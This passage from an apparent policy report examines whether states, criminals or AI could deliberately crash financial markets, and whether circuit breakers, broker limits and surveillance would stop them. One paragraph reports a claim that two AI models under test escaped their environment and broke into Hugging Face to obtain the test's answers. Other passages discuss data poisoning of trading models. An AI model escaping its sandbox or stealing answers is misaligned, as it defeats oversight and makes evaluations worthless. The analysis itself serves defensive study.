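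Sanctioned states have less to lose. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so Moscow no longer has to worry about how a fall in Western bonds would affect that money. But the sanctions also cut many Russian banks off from the brokers and markets they would need for a large sale. That leaves cheaper methods that don't require brokers, such as hacking and spreading false stories. In February 2022, hackers flooded the websites of Ukrainian banks with traffic while people received text messages falsely claiming that cash machines had stopped working. The banks soon recovered, and the American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence within days.

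Iran has done something similar. In 2016, American prosecutors charged seven Iranians with flooding the websites of dozens of American financial institutions with traffic between 2011 and 2013, and said the men worked for companies that served the Revolutionary Guards. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) reports that on 11 March this year, a hacking group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company in retaliation for the war. If the claim is true, a similar attack on a broker or clearing house would be far more serious than a flooded website.

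North Korea attacks financial targets mostly to steal money. American intelligence agencies estimate that its cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year for its weapons programmes. If the FBI is right that North Korea stole $6.34 billion from Binance in October 2026, that one theft was worth about six times as much. A thief who has to sell stolen coins wants a high price and plenty of buyers, so crashing the market would be self-defeating. But North Korea has also attacked banks for other reasons. In March 2013, malicious software wiped computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters, and the South Korean government blamed the North.

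Criminals who bet on a falling price need only a brief fall in one company's shares, as in the Emulex hoax. Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, expect financial firms' own staff to be the most common culprits. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), they describe employees who legally use AI to find profitable loopholes that harm society and even their own employer. They also point out that anyone who deliberately creates market stress can profit by preparing for it.

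Terrorists and other groups that want disorder don't need to profit from an attack, but they have little ability to move a market. American intelligence agencies judge al-Qaeda and ISIS to be much weaker than at their peaks. The two groups' recent plots against the United States have focused on recruiting people there online to carry out violence, which requires neither trading accounts nor skilled hackers.

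*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), by the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, describes three hypothetical scenarios in which attackers have powerful AI. Criminals steal from smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms, highly capable states spy on large banks and central banks, and a "second-tier" state tries to shut down payment and settlement systems. The board did not assign probabilities to these scenarios. The pattern of motives is plausible, because a state spying on a bank needs the bank to keep working.

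### Does AI favour the attacker?

Danielsson and Uthemann think so. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a mathematical model of a run, meaning a rush to sell assets or withdraw money. After a shock, each investor decides whether to run or stay. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. In a crisis, an investor who stays loses c. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run is greater than the system's resilience. In the model, this happens whenever resilience is below

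θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

Here μ is the share of investors that are AI systems, and p is the chance that a human who tries to run gets out in time. AI systems always do. Suppose b is twice c, and p is 0.6. With no AI investors, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. It rises to 40% if half the investors are AI systems, and to 50% if all of them are. A market that breaks when 35% of investors run would be safe with no AI investors, but not in the other two cases.

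This result depends entirely on the assumption that AI escapes more reliably than people do, so it would apply equally to any fast trading program. Danielsson and Uthemann add that AI systems rely on similar data, which makes it easier for them all to run at once, and that a small, coordinated piece of false information could therefore set off a crisis. But the model includes no attacker and no way for anyone to discover that a story is false. In most of the hoaxes described earlier, prices recovered within minutes, as soon as people could check the story.

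Another argument is the "defender's dilemma". Defenders have to watch the whole system, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness, and better AI makes that search easier. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, concludes that defence needs vastly more resources than attack.

The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term, because banks must test software fixes before installing them and often depend on slow suppliers, but it expects defences to improve in the long run. The IMF is less worried about new kinds of attack than about how many firms AI can help attackers reach through shared technology. Fortune's *Major hedge funds targeted in wave of attempted cyberattacks* (2026) quotes one estimate that attackers who could once target 50 organisations can now target 1,000. AI also helps defenders find weaknesses, but some European institutions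 get the best tools later than others, according to the Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats*.

The dilemma describes breaking into a firm better than it describes crashing a market. One weakness may be enough to get into a bank, but an attacker who wants a crisis also needs the damage to spread and last. Danielsson accepts much of this. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he says that firms contain most cyberattacks and that an attack threatens the whole system only if it lands when the system is already under stress. He calls this a "double coincidence". It should be rare, since the typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, according to a database that Danielsson and Uthemann cite.

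Danielsson replies that a state can wait until markets are under stress. Stress is easy to see in market data, and an attack during a crisis is easier to deny. A kind of attack that banks have often handled could then do far more harm, because officials would be busy and people might take a late payment as a sign that the bank was bankrupt. A state could also create the stress itself by first spreading a false report about a bank or disabling a smaller firm.

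Waiting for a market to come under stress seems more realistic than creating the stress. Creating it requires a successful first attack, which has proved difficult. But a hacker who has secretly got into a bank may lose access in the meantime if the bank updates its software, and AI is making those updates more frequent. AI also doesn't provide the billions of dollars needed to push down a large market by selling.

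### The claim about March 2025

The strongest claim that such attacks have already begun comes from *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, a June 2026 essay from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The essay says that several Western financial institutions detected unusual trading by algorithms in March 2025. It suggests that attackers had subtly altered the data and market signals the firms' models relied on, a technique known as *data poisoning*. The essay names no institution, attacker or source, gives no figure for losses, and says the details "remain confidential".

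The attack remains unconfirmed, and little evidence supports it. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, published a long survey of data poisoning in July. None of its four prominent real-world cases is in finance. They are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, datasets scraped from the web, a pro-Russian network that targets AI systems and Wikipedia, and a medical study. The law firm Akin's *Brian Daly Authors Bloomberg Law Article on AI “Data Poisoning” Risks* (2025) shows that a lawyer was warning asset managers about the technique in the same month as the supposed attacks, but the notice describes a risk and no incident.

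Banks have reasons to keep quiet about a successful attack, so the claim could be true. But trading models also go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a faulty data feed, and outsiders can't tell which happened here. The essay also presents the claim that financial war is "just as terribly destructive as bloody war" as Chinese doctrine, but the phrase comes from *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two Chinese colonels that was never official policy.

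### Short selling before 7 October 2023

Trading records are public in far more detail than hacking incidents, but they can mislead. In December 2023, two American law professors, one of them a former SEC commissioner, published evidence that someone might have profited from knowing about Hamas's attack on Israel in advance. Their paper, *Trading on Terror?* (Jackson and Mitts, 2023), reported a sharp rise in short selling of a New York-listed fund that holds Israeli shares. On 2 October, five days before the attack, short sales made up almost all the trading in the fund, according to Axios (*Criticism mounts of professors' controversial Hamas short-selling claims*, 2023).

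They also overstated the earnings from short sales of shares in Leumi, Israel's largest bank, by a factor of 100. They calculated 3.2 billion shekels ($859 million), but Israeli share prices are in agorot, which are hundredths of a shekel, so the correct figure was about 32 million shekels. L'Orient Today's *Tel Aviv bourse says no unusual trading ahead of Oct 7* also reports that, according to the exchange, short positions in Leumi rose in the week ending 21 September and were stable after that.

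Israel's securities regulator reviewed trading straight after the attack and again when the study came out, and found nothing suspicious either time, according to Globes' *ISA*. But it did not examine the New York trading on which the study mainly relied, ABC 17 News reported. Jackson and Mitts corrected the currency error and said the remaining "troubling trading patterns" deserved a wider investigation, according to Full Fact's *Headline about Israelis selling shares ahead of 7 October attack is fake*.

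The pattern in the New York fund is real but hard to interpret. The Economist's *Who made millions trading the October 7th attacks?* reports that an average of 1,581 shares a day were sold short in September, or 17% of the total. That implies total trading of only about 9,300 shares a day, so one large order could dominate the figures. Such an order might not have been a bet on a fall. A dealer can sell a customer a block of shares it doesn't have and obtain them afterwards, which usually appears as a short sale in American data.

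Someone who can see the names on the accounts could settle the question. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people noticed that traders had bought heavily beforehand into options that would pay out if two airlines' share prices fell. The official commission traced 95% of the suspicious trades in United Airlines to one American investor with no conceivable ties to al-Qaeda, who had also bought 115,000 shares in American Airlines. No public investigation has traced the trades in the Israeli fund in this way. Even if one found that a trader had known about the Hamas attack in advance, that trader would have profited from an attack without attacking the market itself.

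### What governments have confirmed

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a state using AI to crash a market. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) warned in general terms that foreign actors were targeting American industries and wealth. The 2026 assessment lists "energy market manipulation" among the methods Russia uses to put pressure on other countries without open war, and adds that Russia often hides and denies its role. It gives no example. Russia's best-known use of energy as pressure was cutting gas deliveries to Europe. That was economic warfare, but the high prices reflected a real shortage.

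The 2026 assessment discusses AI in weapons, hacking, intelligence and chips, but doesn't mention attacks on markets. The public version leaves out secret evidence, and a failed attack might look like an ordinary bad day of trading. A successful attack would be harder to miss. Regulators spent months investigating the 2010 crash and the later Treasury and sterling episodes, and did not identify a hostile state behind any of them.

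### Why a state might hold back

Financial damage spreads across borders, which can deter governments from causing it. In 2003 American officials reportedly considered hacking Iraq's banks to freeze Saddam Hussein's money before the invasion, but dropped the plan because they feared it would disrupt banks in other countries, including the United States.

Trading also leaves records. Exchanges and brokers know which account placed each order, and a front company that suddenly sold billions of dollars of futures would attract questions. Investigations can still be slow, and American authorities took five years to charge the spoofer Navinder Sarao, who was not posing as someone else. It is easier to hide who is behind a hack or a false story, which is another reason a state would probably prefer those methods.

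An attacker that stays hidden cannot coerce its target, because coercion works only if the target knows who is responsible. But a government that reveals itself to make a demand invites retaliation. Many central banks keep their Treasuries in accounts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so Washington could freeze them before a hostile sale was complete. That threat is believable because the United States and its allies froze Russia's reserves in 2022.

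AI could weaken deterrence if it acts without orders. According to Danielsson, two models that OpenAI was testing without its usual safeguards in July 2026 escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. He points out that fines and prison don't deter an AI system. They can still deter the people who run it, but only if investigators can work out whose system it was.

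Deterrence works best in peacetime, when both sides have something to lose. American intelligence agencies report that China currently wants a stable economic relationship with the United States, but has shown it can break into American infrastructure to gain an advantage in a conflict. A war would remove many of the reasons for restraint, because trade would already have collapsed and governments would have frozen each other's assets. The attack on Ukraine's banks in 2022 came nine days before Russia invaded.

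## Do trading halts limit a deliberate attack?

An exchange can stop trading without knowing who is selling or why, whereas deterrence works only if investigators can find the attacker. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that pauses trading automatically when prices move too far. Exchanges designed these rules for panics and mistakes, and they publish them, so an attacker can read them.

### The rules now in force

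American exchanges stop trading in all shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. The levels below come from NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024).

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
| 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
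| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Any time in the trading day |

The exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, after the Dow lost 22.6% in a day. They have since changed the size of the falls that trigger it several times, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms. The Dow fell about 9% during the 2010 flash crash, which didn't trigger the breaker because the first level was 10%. The exchanges later lowered that level to 7%.

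They also introduced price bands for individual shares, called *Limit Up-Limit Down* (LULD). The band follows the share's average price over the previous five minutes, and nobody can trade outside it. In the example on the LULD Plan's website, a share at $25.00 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.

Suppose a false report about this company appears, and a frightened investor wants to sell 8,000 shares at any price. These are the orders from buyers:

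| Price | Shares that buyers want |
|---|---|
| $24.60 | 1,000 |
| $23.90 | 2,000 |
| $23.60 | 3,000 |
| $21.00 | 4,000 |

Without the band, the sale would fill the first three buy orders and half of the fourth, and the price would fall 16% to $21.00. With the band, the investor sells 3,000 shares at the two highest prices, and the other 5,000 stay on offer at $23.75. If they don't all sell within 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the share for at least five minutes. It then collects orders and restarts trading with a single-price auction. If the company has denied the report by then and buyers have returned at $24.80, the investor receives $196,400 in total, compared with $185,200 without the band. If the report is true, the share may reopen well below $21.00.

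Futures have more kinds of trading pause. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) lists the rules that applied to E-minis in July 2024. Trading stopped for five seconds if the price moved too far within a second, and for two minutes if it moved 3.5% within an hour overnight. The price could not move more than 7% in a night. During the day, E-minis stop trading when the whole share market does.

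Many European exchanges use *volatility auctions*. If the next trade in a share would be too far from recent prices, the exchange stops ordinary trading in that share, collects orders for a few minutes and matches them at one price. Each exchange sets its own limits, and no rule stops all European shares at once. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) found that suspending a share may not improve trading in that share, but helps stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares when the market is falling. Against an attacker who wants a fall to spread, limiting the spread is more valuable than improving trading in the suspended share.

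### Do halts calm a falling market?

The American market-wide breaker has started on only five days since 1988, four of them in March 2020, when the pandemic was spreading.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500's lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | –8.0% | –7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | –9.6% | –9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | –12.2% | –12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | –9.8% | –5.2% |

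The index fell further after every halt. On 16 March it fell past the 7% threshold for a halt one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had started trading. Even so, the MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. Quoted prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and prices might have settled without a halt.

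The prospect of a halt could even speed up the fall. Suppose the index is down 6% and a fund needs to raise cash that day. If the fund waits and the decline reaches 7%, it can't sell for 15 minutes, and the price may be much lower afterwards. So the fund sells now, which brings the halt closer. Researchers call this the *magnet effect*.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how investors behave as a trading halt approaches. Investors in the model don't want to be stuck with shares during a halt, because bad news may arrive while they can't sell, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers as a halt gets closer. In E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased as the price neared a trigger, as the model predicted. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*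 reports that Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts of March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have managed without them.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, disagrees. Its researchers studied the same four halts and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before them. The Working Group also saw no magnet effect, reasoning that the index fell past 7% but never reached 13%. That argument is weak, since a magnet effect makes a halt more likely but not certain. Four halts are too few to settle the question, and it is hard to separate the effect of an approaching halt from the effect of the bad news that drove prices down.

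The magnet effect is more convincing when two triggers are close together. The American circuit breaker was first triggered in October 1997, when the Dow had fallen 4.5%. Trading resumed after half an hour, and within 24 minutes the index hit the second level, about 7% down, which closed the market for the day. Regulators and exchanges decided the levels were too low and too close together, and raised them.

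In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both levels on 4 January, the first day of the new rules, and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. China's regulator suspended the breaker that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. After the first halt, investors had good reason to sell before the second.

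South Korea has used its circuit breaker far more often. It stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the main share index, has been down at least 8% for a minute. The first two halts of 2026 came on 4 March, during the US-Iran crisis, and on 9 March, after oil prices jumped (Kim, 2026, *Kospi triggers circuit breaker for 5th time this year*). On 4 March the index closed 12% down, well below the level at which the halt began. On 9 March it recovered a little and closed 5.96% down (The Asia Business Daily, *Reeling from 'War and Oil Price Shock'... KOSPI Closes Down 5.96%*). *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the halt on 6 November was the tenth of the year. There is no public evidence that anyone attacked the market on these days, and ordinary bad news explains the falls.

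The five-second pauses in futures trading have mixed results too. One helped to end the 2010 crash, but Winkelmann and Yao found that pauses may push prices too far when news is genuine. The researchers studied 69 US inflation announcements, 14 of which set off a pause within two seconds. Half a minute after the announcement, E-mini prices had moved further than the news seemed to justify in seven of those 14 cases, but in only about four of the other 55. The pauses may not have caused the difference, because the inflation figures were much more surprising in the 14 cases and the researchers had estimated the justified price from the calmer announcements.

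### When someone causes the fall on purpose

Halts are most useful against false news about a single company. When a false press release sent Emulex's shares down in 2000, there were no price bands to slow the fall. Under today's rules, the exchange would probably have paused trading soon after Bloomberg repeated the release. An automatic pause lasts five minutes, which isn't long enough to find out whether a company has faked its accounts, but an exchange can also halt a share manually until the company has made a statement. Nasdaq did this for Emulex, though only after most of the damage was done.

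Market-wide circuit breakers don't halt trading when false news moves the whole market only slightly. In 2013, for example, a false tweet from AP's hacked account lowered the S&P 500 by about 1%.

An attacker who wants disorder may want to cause a halt, because it makes headlines around the world and stops funds that need cash from selling their shares. But the index has to fall 7% to trigger one, and on an ordinary day an attacker would have to sell between $52 billion and $14 trillion to cause that. This range comes from applying the two formulas used earlier for a 5% fall to trading volumes from 2010. It would take much less selling on a day when the index was already down 6%, but then the halt might well happen without an attacker.

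The American rules also make it harder to set off a halt by distorting a single price. The exchanges measure the fall in an index of 500 companies, because one futures contract or fund can briefly trade at a misleading price. The MWCB Working Group also recommended that a second organisation calculate the index independently. This was meant to guard against technical failures, but it could also help staff notice if a hacker had altered the first calculation.

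The price bands on single shares are weak against slow falls, because each band follows the average price of the last five minutes and so moves down with the share. This is why the exchange's pause never started in Wang and Saxena's simulation when deceived AI agents sold over several minutes. The market-wide breaker doesn't have this problem, because it measures the fall from the previous day's close. American exchanges could add a similar fixed limit for single shares, but it would also stop trading when a company had real bad news. A slow fall does give other investors more time to check a false story and buy.

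### Markets that trade all night

Most of these protections apply only during the day, but American exchanges plan to trade shares 23 hours a day, five days a week. The exchanges proposed overnight price bands, warning that conditions at night "may exacerbate the risk" of sudden price moves like those of the flash crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. The SEC approved the proposal in 2026.

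The new bands apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., and each share's main exchange calculates them. The exchanges will collect data on the new overnight market and use it to replace these bands with better limits, which they hope to introduce by the end of 2027, according to PRIA's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings*. Neither set of bands covers the early morning and evening sessions between the overnight hours and the main trading day.

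Cryptocurrency exchanges never close, and no rule can halt them all at once. On Friday 10 October 2025, after the US stock market had closed for the weekend, President Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell more than 10% within hours, and many smaller coins lost over half their value. In about a day, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of bets customers had made with borrowed money, a record at the time.

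Many crypto exchanges let customers borrow heavily, so someone with $1,000 might control $10,000 of bitcoin and lose the whole deposit in a 10% fall. A stockbroker may give a customer until the end of the day to send more money, but a crypto exchange's program usually sells the coins immediately. These automatic sales speed up feedback selling, and nobody can halt trading.

Some traders suspected that someone had deliberately exploited a weakness in how Binance priced its customers' collateral, but nobody has proved it. Binance compensated customers with roughly $280 million. The announcement that started the fall was real, but a convincing fake at the same hour could have set off the same kind of forced sales before anyone checked it. A later recovery in prices wouldn't have restored the bets the exchanges had already closed.

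A halt on a single crypto exchange could make things worse for its customers, because they would be unable to sell while the price kept moving elsewhere. A halt works best when it covers every place where people trade the asset, or at least the main one.

### Cancelling trades and supporting prices

If a halt comes too late, an exchange can cancel trades made at absurd prices. This takes away the attacker's profit on those trades and returns the victims' shares. American exchanges did this after the 2010 flash crash, and in March 2020 options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

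The threat of cancellation can also drive buyers away when they are most needed. Some firms stopped trading in 2010 partly because they feared that cancellations would leave them with only one side of a deal, such as a bet on falling prices just as the market recovered. Cancelling is safest when everyone knows beforehand which trades will stand. American exchanges have since published clearer thresholds for cancelling trades, but the London Metal Exchange had to decide about nickel during the crisis, and then spent years defending its decision in court.

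Cancelling trades can't rescue a fund that has run out of cash, but a central bank can lend to it or buy what it is selling. In September 2022 British government bonds fell sharply after the government announced large tax cuts. Many pension funds had bet on these bonds with borrowed money and had to sell bonds to meet margin calls, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England offered to buy long-term bonds, and the interest rate on 30-year bonds fell by about one percentage point that day. It bought about £19 billion over two and a half weeks, far less than it had offered to buy. The Bank would have responded the same way if an attacker had started the spiral.

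Central banks can't stop every fall quickly. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero on Sunday 15 March 2020, and the S&P 500 fell 12% the next day. It rose 6% on Tuesday, after the Fed announced a programme to support short-term lending to companies, but fell far enough on Wednesday to trigger another trading halt. Central banks also can't create nickel or oil, or print another country's currency, as Britain found in 1956.

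### Would a halt for faulty AI work?

The existing circuit breakers stop trading by both people and programs. Breeden suggested exploring a market-wide kill switch that would respond specifically to faulty AI models, but the Bank of England has not announced a plan to introduce one.

South Korea already has something similar for older kinds of trading program, called a *sidecar*. When share-index futures rise or fall by 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program-trading orders in the same direction for five minutes. Other investors can still trade. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that the exchange had done this 49 times on its main market in 2026 by late September, nearly double the number in 2008. On two consecutive days in July, share prices kept falling after the sidecar until they triggered the full circuit breaker.

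*Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports critics' claims that orders pile up during the five-minute pause and flood in afterwards, and that investors rush to trade before it begins. The United States introduced sidecars in 1988 and dropped them in 1999, after the SEC found that halts could interfere with price formation. This suggests that stopping one kind of trader for a few minutes isn't enough to stop a broad fall. It doesn't prove that a halt for AI would fail, because real news drove the worst days in Korea, and no pause can reverse that.

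The exchange would also need to know which orders came from AI. It can see which firm sent an order, but not necessarily whether a language model, a conventional program or a person made the decision. European rules already require firms to record which algorithm was responsible for an order, and regulators could extend this to AI agents. An order that an AI agent suggested and a small investor approved would be harder to classify.

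Deciding that a model is faulty is harder still. If thousands of agents sell a bank's shares because of a report that it is insolvent, they are making a mistake only if the report is false, and it may take an hour for anyone to find out. Ordinary circuit breakers avoid this problem because they depend only on prices. Chen suggests that regulators look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading, which could work for AI trading too. For example, an exchange could check whether buyers had vanished from the order book without judging anyone's reasons for selling.

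The decision would also have to be fast. In March 2020, staff at CME, the futures exchange, were already on a call with the share exchanges when each halt began, and they still took about a minute to stop futures trading by hand. In 2010 the E-mini fell 1.7% in 15 seconds. An automatic switch would be quick enough, but an attacker could try to set it off, either by breaking into the system that controls it or by tricking enough agents into selling. The switch would also stop any AI agents that were buying.

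A British switch would cover only trading that British authorities can control, and many of the same models would keep trading in New York. Starting with brokers would be easier. They could apply the automatic freeze from Wang and Saxena's simulation to their own customers' agents, which would not require a new power over the whole market or an agreement between countries about which models were at fault.

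## Can trading rules and surveillance catch an attacker in time?

Trading halts apply to everyone and start only after prices have moved. Other controls apply to a single customer or order, and a few take effect before the order reaches the exchange. An attacker who wants to sell billions of dollars of futures has to get past all of these controls, but they don't apply to someone who posts a false story and never trades.

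### At the broker

Exchanges accept orders only from member firms, so most attackers would need a broker. American brokers must check each customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and compare the name with sanctions lists. If the customer is a company, they must also ask who owns and controls it. These checks keep a sanctioned bank from opening an account in its own name. Front companies are harder to spot, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a government database, so investigators have less to check against what a company tells its broker.

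Identity checks don't help when criminals take over a customer's account. In the first four months of 2025, hackers made more than ¥300 billion (about $2 billion) of unauthorised trades through customers' accounts at Japanese brokers, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency. Typically they sold the victim's shares and used the money to push up the price of thinly traded shares they already owned.

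The order then has to pass the broker's limits. Some American brokers used to let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC ended this in November 2010 with the Market Access Rule, which requires the broker's own systems to block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes.

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, broke this rule. On 1 August 2012 it introduced new trading software, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. An old, unused function on that server was reactivated and kept sending orders without detecting that they had already been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares. Staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Knight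 lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue within days.

Two things could have stopped it. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

European rules are more detailed. Since 2018, firms that trade by algorithm have had to test their programs, cap the price and size of each order, and keep a *kill switch* that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. Their monitoring systems must alert staff within five seconds of a problem. Britain kept these rules after it left the EU.

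Trading controls and surveillance didn't prevent a mistaken sale by Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022. A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed the figure into the wrong box and created an order to sell $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to a program that would sell it over the day. A pop-up had shown the trader 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader was able to dismiss them all. The program sold $1.4 billion in about 15 minutes before the trader cancelled the rest. The staff who monitored the firm's trades were slow to respond.

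British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in May 2024 over mistaken trades, and Germany's regulator added almost €13 million. Together, the fines were more than the $48 million the bank had lost on the trades.

No software enforced Knight's limit, and Citigroup's warnings could be dismissed. Limits that nobody can override would also restrict a saboteur on a firm's staff, a hacker using its systems or a deceived AI agent, because they apply regardless of motive. In the simulation described earlier, hard limits outside the language model did much to prevent crashes. Many firms don't seem to have such controls for AI. In a Wolters Kluwer survey cited by Wang and Saxena, 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or a procedure for reporting their failures. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software, and the survey covered banks in general, not just trading.

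Trading limits would not have stopped the 2010 sale that set off the flash crash, because the fund could easily afford it and any broker would probably have accepted it.

### What the records show, and when

Once an order reaches the exchange, software and staff look for suspicious patterns, such as large orders that a trader repeatedly cancels. Spotting a pattern doesn't always stop the trader. On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, CME wrote to Navinder Sarao about his orders, and he was still spoofing almost four years later.

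Brokers also have to report suspicious customers. In Britain and the EU they must tell the regulator without delay, even if the order never led to a trade. American brokers generally have 30 days to file a report after noticing suspicious activity. They may file sooner, but the deadline works better for money laundering than for a crash that lasts half an hour.

The most complete record is the *Consolidated Audit Trail*, a database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and share options. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges to build it, after regulators had spent months piecing together the 2010 crash from separate records. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. Under its original timetable, they report each day's activity by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, and regulators get a corrected version several days later. So regulators can use it to investigate a crash but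 not to stop one.

In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to include customers' names, addresses and years of birth in the database, because a hacker could have stolen them. Regulators now see a code for each customer and have to ask the broker for the name. In July a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement for funding the database, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of the whole system. The SEC also lost roughly 15% of its staff that year.

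The database doesn't include futures, which a different regulator, the CFTC, oversees. If an attacker sold E-minis in Chicago while betting against shares in New York, investigators would have to combine two sets of records, as they did in 2010.

### Jane Street in India

India's case against the American trading firm Jane Street is a good recent example of how regulators find a pattern that crosses markets, and how hard it is to agree on what it means. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the firm of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. Huge numbers of people trade options on this index, contracts that pay out according to its level on a set day.

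According to SEBI's order, Jane Street bought large amounts of the banks' shares and futures on the morning of 17 January 2024, which pushed the index up. At the same time it built an options position about seven times as large that would pay out if the index fell. In the afternoon it sold the shares and futures. It lost about $7 million on these and made about $88 million on the options.

SEBI's theory is that Jane Street accepted the usual loss on a round trip in shares because it had a much larger bet in index options. This was feasible because trading in index options that day was worth more than 300 times the trading in the shares. Someone watching only the share market would have seen a losing trade.

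SEBI began looking into the trading because of a lawsuit and press coverage, according to *Sebi unravels Jane Street’s ‘sinister’ trades*, not because routine surveillance had found the pattern. In April 2024 Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium, which had hired some of its traders, over a secret and very profitable Indian options strategy. That July SEBI asked the National Stock Exchange (NSE) to examine Jane Street's trading. It received the exchange's report in November and warned the firm in February 2025. In July 2025 it barred the firm from the market and froze its alleged gains.

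Jane Street denies manipulation and says it was doing ordinary *index arbitrage*, buying something where it is cheap and selling a close equivalent where it is expensive. Arbitrage also involves opposite positions in two markets, so the trades alone can't settle whether the firm manipulated them. The difference in size between its positions counts against the firm, because arbitrage positions normally roughly offset each other. But the firm says that earlier surveillance reports by NSE and by SEBI itself found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*).

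Jane Street's lawyer also argued in October that shares in the index sometimes rose while the firm was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). This weakens the manipulation case for those moments but doesn't disprove it, because other people were also buying and prices might have risen further without the firm's sales.

The dispute has mostly been about documents. In 2025 the appeals tribunal told SEBI to explain why it was withholding some records and to pause its own hearings, which delayed any final order, Asianet Newsable reported. The tribunal adjourned the case again in February 2026, according to Business Today's *Jane Street vs Sebi* (2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 6 October, SEBI's lawyer said the firm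 already had more than 10 gigabytes of data and that the order could "probably be vacated" if the firm explained its trades satisfactorily. By then, 15 months after the order, the tribunal had not ruled on whether Jane Street had manipulated the market.

SEBI moved much faster to secure the disputed money than it has to decide whether Jane Street is guilty. Jane Street deposited the 48.4 billion rupees ($503 million) within two weeks, and SEBI lifted the trading ban, but by October 2026 the firm had still not resumed trading in India.

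SEBI also learned from the case what pattern to look for. In September 2026 it acted against two related companies, accusing them of using futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less liquid shares and profit from options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

### How long it takes

| Case | When it happened | First arrest, guilty plea, order or fine | Delay |
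|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex hoax | August 2000 | August 2000 | 6 days |
| Knight Capital | August 2012 | October 2013 | 14 months |
| Jane Street (alleged, example day) | January 2024 | July 2025 | 17 months |
| Michael Coscia, spoofing | From August 2011 | July 2013 | 23 months |
| Citigroup | May 2022 | May 2024 | 24 months |
| Navinder Sarao, spoofing | From April 2010 | April 2015 | 5 years |
| JPMorgan traders, spoofing | From 2008 | October 2018 (one former trader's guilty plea) | 10 years |

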